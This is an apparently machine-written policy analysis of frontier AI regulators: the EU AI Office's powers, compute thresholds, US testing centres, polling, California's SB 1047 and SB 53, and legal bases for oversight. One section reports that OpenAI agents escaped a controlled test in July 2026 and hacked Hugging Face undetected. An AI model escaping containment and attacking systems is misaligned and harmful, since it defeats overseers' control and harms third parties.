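# Mandates and operating models for frontier AI safety regulators

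## What a frontier AI regulator is, and which bodies do the work now

A frontier AI regulator is a public body that can set or enforce binding duties for the companies that train the most capable AI models. In August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained powers to investigate and fine these companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and China supervises public AI services through its internet regulator. At national level, the United States and the United Kingdom have so far relied mainly on expert centres that test models by agreement with the developers. Not all of these bodies are regulators, because some cannot order a company to do anything.

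### Frontier models and training computation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on the subject, reserves the term for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could seriously threaten public safety. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and one that evades human control by deception. The word "could" is important because many of the precautions the paper proposes come before anyone knows what a new model can do. The definition excludes narrow systems. A program built only to search for toxic compounds may be very dangerous, but the paper recommends more targeted law for it.

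A legislator cannot simply copy this definition into a statute. A developer needs to know before training starts whether the law will cover the model, and at that point there is no model to test. Legislators have therefore turned to a figure that the developer already has, the amount of computation the training run will use. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. For language models, a common approximation is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need

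6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

Anderljung and colleagues used 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold. Using 2023 estimates, they put the cost of a training run that size at around $100 million or more for computing alone. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁵ would cost about $10 million.

They defended the proxy partly because models trained with more computation have tended to show broader and deeper abilities. They also considered it practical, because the number is objective and a company that can afford such a large training run can also afford to comply. They suggested that the law could exempt everyone below the same figure, so that universities and small firms far below it could be sure the law did not apply to them.

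Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after about 3.3 years a run of 10²⁵ operations would match what once took 10²⁶, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. A second developer can also take a freely released model below the threshold and train it further until the total computation exceeds the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested possible fixes for both problems: a threshold that falls by formula as algorithms improve, and minimum rules for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. They did not settle on a definition, and none of the options fully satisfied them.

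EU law uses a lower threshold and relies on it less. Its category of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models "with systemic risk" covers the most advanced models at a given point in time and any others with an equivalent impact, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, provides for the threshold to change with algorithms and hardware and for capability tests to supplement it. The power to designate models lets the Commission cover some that a fixed threshold would miss, but it also means that a developer just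 under the threshold cannot be sure that it has no extra duties.

### The 2023 proposal

In the same white paper, Anderljung and colleagues set out what a regime for such models would need, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model often fail, and a model spreads fast once someone steals or publishes it. Their example of the last was LLaMa, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted it on several websites, against Meta's terms.

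They proposed three building blocks. Governments would support a process for writing and revising safety standards. Developers would register and report to government, with legal protection for whistleblowers, so that officials could anticipate new developments. Governments would also have a way to make companies comply, and the paper described several options. Voluntary certification would help but probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could demand information, inspect sites, publish violations and impose fines. The strictest option was to require a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, or even to develop one. They thought licensing was appropriate only for the highest-risk activities.

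In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the paper by three of its contributors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether the United States needed a new agency for all this or could use an existing department. They noted that some of their co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and said it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason. The paper itself warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that a government could abuse the power to stop a model.

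### Regulators, testing institutes and coordinating offices

The simplest way to tell today's bodies apart is to ask what happens when a company refuses.

The AI Office can act against a company that refuses to cooperate. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers available since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand information and access to a model, require measures against a risk, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", meetings in which its staff and a provider go through the provider's risk measures, and it keeps the formal powers for cases that these meetings don't resolve. It soon used the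 mildest of those powers, the request for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

These powers legally belong to the Commission, which has exclusive authority over the duties of GPAI providers and must entrust the work to the AI Office, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88*. The Office is therefore a department of the EU's executive. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Other bodies also enforce the Act. National authorities apply its transparency rules and prohibitions to most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

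A testing institute has a regulator's expertise but not its powers. The main American example is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under President Trump's direction, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). The current name matches Trump's later instruction that federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

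NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. CAISSI also assesses foreign systems, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents US interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. None of the listed tasks would let it compel an unwilling developer to take part. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests models by agreement.

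A coordinating office gets other bodies to work together but does not test models or bind companies itself. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. CBS News, in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, reported that its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force is to coordinate with the federal government and lead its engagement with industry, consumers and religious groups. Some of its leaders run agencies with legal powers, but the announcement, as CBS News describes it, gave the force itself no legal powers over developers. The accord that six technology companies had signed the week before is voluntary, though Trump called its standards "morally binding". The companies committed to internal evaluations, audits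 by an outside firm and reviews by their boards.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Body | Legal basis | Can it compel companies? | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of January 2024; AI Act, Article 88 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Supervises GPAI models and enforces their providers' duties |
| CAISSI (United States) | Executive decision within the Commerce Department | No; it works through voluntary agreements | Tests models for national-security risks and supports voluntary standards |
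| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Executive decision | No; access depends on agreement | Tests models and researches safeguards |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | State statute of 2025 | Yes; the Attorney General can seek penalties in court | Receive reports of critical safety incidents; enforce developers' duties |
| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services, and Attorney General | State statute (the RAISE Act) | Yes, once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Oversee frontier developers; enforce their duties |
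| Illinois: authorities named in the state's frontier AI law | State statute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | National laws and administrative rules | Yes | Registers and reviews AI services offered to the public, and controls their content |

Official descriptions by the European Commission and NIST support the first two rows. The other rows are provisional, and any point that depends on them should be checked against the text of the relevant law.

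Several of these bodies do more than one job. The European AI Office, for example, must both promote the use of AI in Europe and police it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. One handles AI safety, another handles regulation and compliance, and the other four cover areas such as robotics, health and innovation policy.

### Moore's strategic triangle

A public body needs more than the power to compel. Mark Moore, a scholar of public management at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, helped develop a test that covers the other requirements. *On Creating Public Value* (Moore and Khagram, 2004) traces the test to when the school sent Moore to Harvard Business School to learn about management in business. The lessons needed adapting because a government agency is funded by taxes and shares authority over its money with many other people, who often disagree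 about what would count as a good result.

The outcome was the "strategic triangle", a set of three questions for anyone who runs a public organisation. What result of value to the public does it seek? Who will give it legitimacy, authority and money? What operational capacity will it use to deliver the result? For a frontier AI regulator, the result might be fewer severe accidents and misuses, with tolerable harm to innovation. Its legitimacy, authority and money come from legislatures, executives, courts and the public. Its operational capacity consists of staff, money, information, computing power and working procedures.

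The people behind the second corner are those who can grant or withdraw an agency's authority and funds, and those who can influence them. Moore and Khagram call them the "authorizing environment". These people want different things from the same programme, and Moore and Khagram argue that they often pass the conflict down to the agency, although in principle they settle it when they write the mandate. An AI Office with orders both to promote AI and to restrain the most advanced AI developers has inherited such a conflict.

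Success is also hard to show. An agency can't use sales to measure what its work is worth, as a car maker can, so it needs another measure. *Creating Public Value* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a teaching note for public leaders, separates outputs, the things an organisation does, from outcomes, the changes in people's lives that justify them. A regulator can easily count the models it has tested, but nobody can count the disasters it has prevented, which are the outcome it exists for. Its funders must therefore keep paying for a benefit they cannot see, which leaves the second corner weaker than it would be for a school system, for example.

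Moore and colleagues say a strategy must be complete, with an answer at every corner of the triangle, and coherent, with answers that fit together. Coherence is harder, because a change at one corner means rechecking the other two. If a legislature lowers its threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the law covers more models, so the regulator needs more evaluators, and more companies have a reason to lobby against its budget. A regulator given a broader purpose but the same staff and allies may protect the public less than it did before.

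The authors concede that the idea is almost trivial at one level. It is useful for exposing plans that skip a corner, as plans for AI oversight do. Officials cannot use it to work out how many evaluators are enough or how much support will survive an election.

### When a corner is missing

A regulator without staff has to take companies' safety frameworks (written plans for assessing and controlling severe risks) largely on trust. The EU is the closest current case. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people just before its new powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The Office does have some capacity. It held dialogues with providers for a year before August 2026,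 and it sent formal requests within weeks of gaining the power to do so. But testing a developer's risk assessment against the model itself takes many more people than requesting documents, and those people need skills that developers also want to hire.

An expert body without legal powers may understand a model very well, but it depends on the developer for access, and the developer decides what to do about its findings. Accepting this for a time is reasonable because a government can set up such a body without waiting for legislation, and companies may share more with testers who cannot punish them. The arrangement protects least against a developer with something to hide, which can decline to take part or withhold important information.

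A regulator that lacks political support can lose its powers. The US AI Safety Institute was never a regulator, but its history shows how quickly a body that rests on one executive decision can be remade by another. A statute is slower to change but offers no guarantee. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, though according to Lawfare the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Even a regulator that keeps its powers may leave the strongest ones unused if it expects no backing from its own government and thinks it would lose a fight with a large company.

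## Securing political authorisation and finding out what the public expects

Each group that authorises a regulator can withhold its support in a different way. A legislature can refuse to pass the law, or underfund the agency afterwards. A president or governor can veto the bill, or sign it and appoint people who will not enforce it. Courts can strike down a rule or overturn a fine. Voters can replace the politicians who backed the regulator. Companies have no formal say, but they can lobby against the bill, challenge the law in court, or share as little information as the law allows.

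People who favour regulation can also obstruct each other. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat likely to become House speaker in January 2027, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the calls to slow down

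In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) from OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, another technology company. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Legislators could then cite a real case, whereas earlier arguments had relied mostly on predictions. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited the attack when they announced a bill on AI agents in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

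But the debate had started before the attack. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier developers, by 23 July, which is probably too soon for the attack to have inspired it. Most Americans also already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In surveys for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% chose "too little" over "too much" or "about the right amount" in February and March, and 68% did in June and July, a change well within the margin of error. The later interviews ended on 19 July, before most of the news about the attack.

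In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, after the attack and a month of public warnings, two-thirds of Americans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The two surveys had different pollsters and wording, so small changes between them mean little, but they show no sign of a surge in demand for regulation. The attack seems to have made politicians treat an existing demand as urgent.

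On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, added to the pressure with an essay urging slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump rejected the call two days later. He called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

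AI companies might support a binding slowdown for at least two reasons. A rule that applies to every company lets each one slow down without losing ground to the others. A less flattering reason is that the largest developers can bear compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals. In either case, a company that supports a slowdown in general may still oppose a bill's specific fines or audits.

Congress did not act before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, and the House had one working week left before its break. Trump chose the voluntary accord with six companies instead.

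### What the exit polls measured

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called one issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, 56% in total, but reports differ on what the issue was. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* applies the figures to data centres alone. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Lau and colleagues both give the issue as "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes "AI data centers" as a major factor for over half of voters.

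These reports may all rest on the same interviews. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) describes a single poll of tens of thousands of voters that the firm SSRS ran for several news organisations. Anyone citing the 56% in a legislative argument should find the questionnaire first.

None of the reported wordings mentions safety testing, catastrophes or a regulator. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would both count towards the 56%. The anger at local meetings was mostly about the local effects of data centres. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* lists noise, falling property values, and demands on energy and water.

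The question also let voters call any number of issues crucial. When CNN asked for a single top concern, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, while smaller shares chose health care, foreign policy or crime, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Those six shares add up to 100%, so AI was probably not on the list, and its absence doesn't show where voters would have ranked it. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) interpreted the result as a referendum on Trump, driven partly by frustration with the economy.

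Public views on data centres and AI policy are somewhat connected. CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters also oppose a data centre in their community. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the survey offered AI standards as an alternative. That suggests about a third of the ban's supporters would have settled for rules on AI. However, the institute campaigns for such rules, and survey respondents tend to choose a compromise when offered one.

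In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and the summer, while the share who wanted more regulation hardly changed. This suggests that the opposition is not mainly a demand for AI safety rules, because in that case both figures should have risen.

The 56% is therefore good evidence that AI, in some form, had become an election issue, but not that most voters asked for a safety regulator. Other polls offer supporters of a regulator stronger evidence.

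### Support for rules and distrust of government

Large majorities want more AI regulation when pollsters ask about it directly. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In the AI Policy Institute survey, respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that few people want a complete halt, because most think the United States needs AI to compete.

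Most Americans also doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in it to do so, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found a similar share. If 68% think the government has done too little and 67% doubt its ability, at least 35% (68 + 67 − 100) must think both, though this minimum is rough because the figures come from different surveys.

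Some of the distrust depends on who holds office. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, under Trump, the figure had fallen to 61% for Republicans and risen to 74% for Democrats. People seem to judge the administration as much as its ability to regulate, so a regulator that outlasts a president may see its supporters and critics switch sides.

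The public agrees even less on who should do the regulating. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, respondents had to pick one overseer, and no option reached 30%. When a later Fox poll asked about each option separately, 54% assigned "a great deal" of responsibility to the technology industry and 51% to the federal government. A sponsor of a federal agency could quote the later poll to show support, and an opponent could quote the earlier one. Neither party has much of an advantage in championing a regulator, as about four in ten Americans trust neither on AI, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

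| Poll and sample | Question, in summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Technology industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 adults | How confident are you in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 67% not too confident or not at all |
| CBS News, May 2026, 2,064 adults | Will government policy make sure that AI is used appropriately? | Two-thirds: probably or certainly not |
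| Fox News, reported by Balara, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put the public interest or innovation first? | Public interest 80%, innovation 19% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults (1,330 in February–March) | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times, September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
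| AP-NORC, reported by Boston 25 News, September 2026, 2,140 adults | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 8 in 10: extremely or very |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, reported by The Pulse of NH, October 2026, 2,545 adults | Which party do you trust to handle AI? | Democrats 26%, Republicans 19%, neither 49% |

### The votes a federal law needs

In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues give the Republicans 173 House seats, which leaves three undecided. Democrats can pass a bill in the House alone. In the Senate they need 60 votes to end debate. If Trump vetoes the bill, they need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. With every seat filled and every member voting, the numbers are:

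| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 (about 18%) |

If Democrats win all three undecided seats, the last number falls to 28. Each Democrat who votes no raises each of the three numbers by one. An override takes two-thirds of the members who vote, so absences lower the threshold. If 30 House Republicans were absent, the threshold would fall to 270 of 405 votes, and 11 Republican votes would be enough. Absences do not lower the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate.

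Winning over four Republican senators looks feasible, since Republicans have co-sponsored several AI safety bills. Overriding a veto would be much harder. In the October ABC poll, 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But 80% of "MAGA" Republicans, who make up about six in ten of the party's supporters, approved of Trump's handling of AI, as did 49% of the rest. That puts approval among all Republicans at about 68% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 49%). A Republican who voted to override would have the support of most of the party's voters on regulation, but would be opposing a president whose handling of AI most of them approve of.

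The existing alliances are also fragile. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not accepted the changes. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has a Republican co-chair and more than two dozen members, but they come from both parties, so it probably includes far fewer than 31 Republicans.

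The veto therefore gives Trump a say in what the bill contains. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this, arguing that the need to survive a veto creates an opening for light-touch rules. Supporters of stronger rules could try to attach them to a bill that the president would be reluctant to veto, as members of both parties are trying to do by adding chip-export limits to the annual defence bill. Committees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature.

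The states are another route, because the president cannot veto their laws. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states.

### What California gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53

A bill may have to drop many of its provisions before an executive will sign it, as happened in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes fierce opposition from industry, involving 165 companies and organisations. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists most of the provisions dropped from the first bill.

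| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Before training | Safety protocol and cybersecurity in place first | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of computation for a first violation | $1 million |

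The cut in maximum penalties, shown in the last row, is larger for models that cost more to train. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times SB 53's maximum. For a $1 billion training run, it would have allowed a hundred times SB 53's maximum. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek penalties for harms that AI caused, according to a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*.

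Some of these provisions survived until late in the process. In July 2025 SB 53 still required annual audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the bill no longer required audits, and it set a higher revenue threshold for counting a company as a large frontier developer. The committee says these changes were meant to answer the bill's opponents. Yet it had approved the earlier version by 10 votes to none, so the person Wiener still had to satisfy was probably the governor.

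The concessions don't address one of Newsom's main stated objections. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the Governor of California complained that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 is also limited to frontier developers, and its higher revenue threshold exempts more of them from its strictest duties. Newsom had other objections, including one that Lawfare describes as a complaint about blanket restrictions. Still, the biggest changes were to provisions that would have cost companies money or let outsiders check their work.

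In return, California got a law that requires companies to report incidents and protects whistleblowers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the enforcement "more 'trust' than 'verify'", because catching a company that breaks its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. It also noted a possible benefit, which is that courts could later use the published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

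A weak law can also be strengthened later, and Lawfare notes that SB 53 has a state department recommend updates every year. But the companies that opposed audits in 2025 will have the same reasons to oppose them next time. A sponsor who has to compromise should probably protect the power to check companies' claims before the size of the fines, because a regulator has to find a violation before it can fine a company for it.

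### Narrow and wide mandates

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, but most people's worries about AI concern everyday life. In the summer Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found similar majorities on privacy and jobs.

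The public is worried about severe risks as well. In the October ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A regulator with a narrow mandate could act on loss of control and the most serious hacking, but it could not help workers who had lost jobs to AI or parents worried about chatbots.

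One argument for a wider mandate is that it would help the agency survive. Parents' groups, unions and privacy campaigners would have a reason to defend its budget, and the agency could show results that people notice, such as a product made safe for children. Voters who hear there is now an "AI regulator" may also expect it to deal with the harms that most people worry about, and blame it when it doesn't.

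Supporters of a narrow mandate reply that these are different jobs. Someone who can test whether a model helps to make a biological weapon has no special knowledge of employment law, and other agencies already handle privacy and labour disputes. Each new subject also brings new opponents. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in 2025. Only a dozen were AI safety bills, while 33 were broad consumer-protection bills like Colorado's. The broad bills made little progress and Colorado delayed its law, but SB 53 passed.

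That comparison is weaker than it seems. SB 1047 also targeted catastrophic risks, and it failed. SB 53 had lost its audits and most of its penalties by the time it passed, so it may have succeeded more because its powers were weak than because its subject was narrow. A dozen bills in one year is also a small sample.

Legislators can respond to the wider worries without making one agency responsible for all of them. Senator Mark Warner's proposals, as Crowell & Moring describe them, include a testing process led by NIST and a separate fund for retraining workers. For a new regulator with a small staff, this division seems better than a wide mandate, but it works only if the other bills pass too. If Congress creates the safety regulator and then drops the help for workers, many voters will conclude that Congress ignored them.

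### Does legitimacy depend on public recognition?

Distrust of government would matter most if a regulator's legitimacy depended on public belief. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that it does for those who govern through AI, including private companies and public agencies. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders use it rightfully. Good performance does not guarantee that belief. He gives the example of social media companies, which gave billions of people new ways to speak but still faced a crisis over why a few firms should set the rules. He recommends making rules in institutions that people already accept, explaining them in familiar terms, and giving people a real way to challenge decisions.

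That definition equates legitimacy with recognition, so legitimacy depends on recognition automatically. Abiri's further claim, that voluntary compliance and lasting policy also depend on recognition, can be tested. The evidence on frontier AI is mixed. Pew's figures fit his view, since confidence in the government moved in opposite directions among Republicans and Democrats, which a shared judgement of its performance would not explain. But California's law binds companies whether or not most Californians have heard of it.

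A frontier AI regulator exercises power directly over a small number of companies, which may comply because they fear a fine or a lawsuit, whatever the public thinks. Public recognition of its authority matters more when a legislature reviews the agency's budget, or when the agency does something that people feel, such as suspending a model that millions of them use. The need for that recognition could arise within a week, even after years in which the agency needed little of it.

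The polls cannot settle the matter, because they measure confidence in "the government" or in political parties, and people may have more or less confidence in a particular agency. A better test would be to survey people about a named regulator before and after it restricted a popular model, and to compare those who had read its reasons with those who had only heard the decision.

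## Choosing the legal basis: statute, executive order or voluntary agreement

The legal basis for a regulator's powers affects what it can demand of companies, how soon it can start and how easily a later government can get rid of it. The options range from a full statute to a voluntary agreement. In between, a president or minister can give orders to officials, or an official can apply to AI a power that the legislature granted for another purpose.

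| Legal basis | What it can compel | Time to create | Who can undo it | Challenge in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whatever the legislature writes, within the constitution | Usually one to five years | The legislature or a court; for a US state law, also Congress | Companies can attack the law itself or a decision under it |
| Executive order | Action by government agencies; it binds companies only where a statute already allows that | Weeks | The president who signed it, or the next one | Possible if the order exceeds the president's authority; a voluntary scheme offers little to attack |
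| Borrowed statutory power | Only what the older statute allows | As little as a day | The agency, the president, Congress or a court | Companies and customers can argue that the agency stretched the statute |
| Voluntary agreement | Nothing directly | Weeks | Any party, by leaving | Rare, though cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust claims |

### Statutes in Europe and the American states

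The EU AI Act gives its regulator the widest powers of any current Western law, and it took the longest to produce. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers until August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal.

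These powers legally belong to the Commission, not the AI Office. A future Commission that lost interest could therefore merge the Office into another department, but it would still have a legal duty to supervise GPAI providers. Only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can remove that duty, by amending the Act. A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

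American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a little under two years after Senator Wiener introduced its vetoed predecessor. California gave the work to its Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General rather than to a new agency, whereas New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside an existing department. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

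| Law | Who oversees developers or receives their reports | Who enforces | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (GPAI rules) | AI Office | The Commission, by its own decision | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General, in court | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, in court | From 1 January 2027 |
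| Illinois, SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The Commission can impose a fine itself, and the company then has to go to court to overturn it. In California, the Attorney General has to go to court to get a penalty. This requirement protects companies from a hasty regulator, but it also makes enforcement depend on an elected official who has many other cases and may not want to spend years on one about AI.

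### A statute that grants no power over companies

The federal testing centre has no statute of its own, but H.R. 9363, a House bill, would give it one. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The new centre would test models under voluntary agreements, much as the existing one does, and its director would not have "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

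The bill would mainly make the centre harder to abolish. A Commerce Secretary can currently rename or close it simply by deciding to, whereas under the bill closing it early would take an act of Congress. Congress could still leave it unfunded, because the bill only authorises $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, and later spending bills would have to provide the money. The centre would also expire five years after the bill became law.

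Under another clause, no federal, state, local or tribal government could regulate a company's related activity using information the company had given the centre. A developer will share more with testers who can't pass its secrets to a prosecutor, but if its documents revealed a serious weakness, California's Attorney General could not use them to regulate the developer. The centre's own test results may fall outside the ban, because the director could publish its evaluations, but the drafting is unclear.

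The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill is not law by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The June 2026 order on testing before release

President Trump's order on frontier models shows how quickly the executive can act and how much a draft can change in a few weeks. In May the administration withdrew an earlier version after technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

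The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and may have no other way to find out because the tests are classified. It can also give the government early access and help officials choose the companies that will use the model first.

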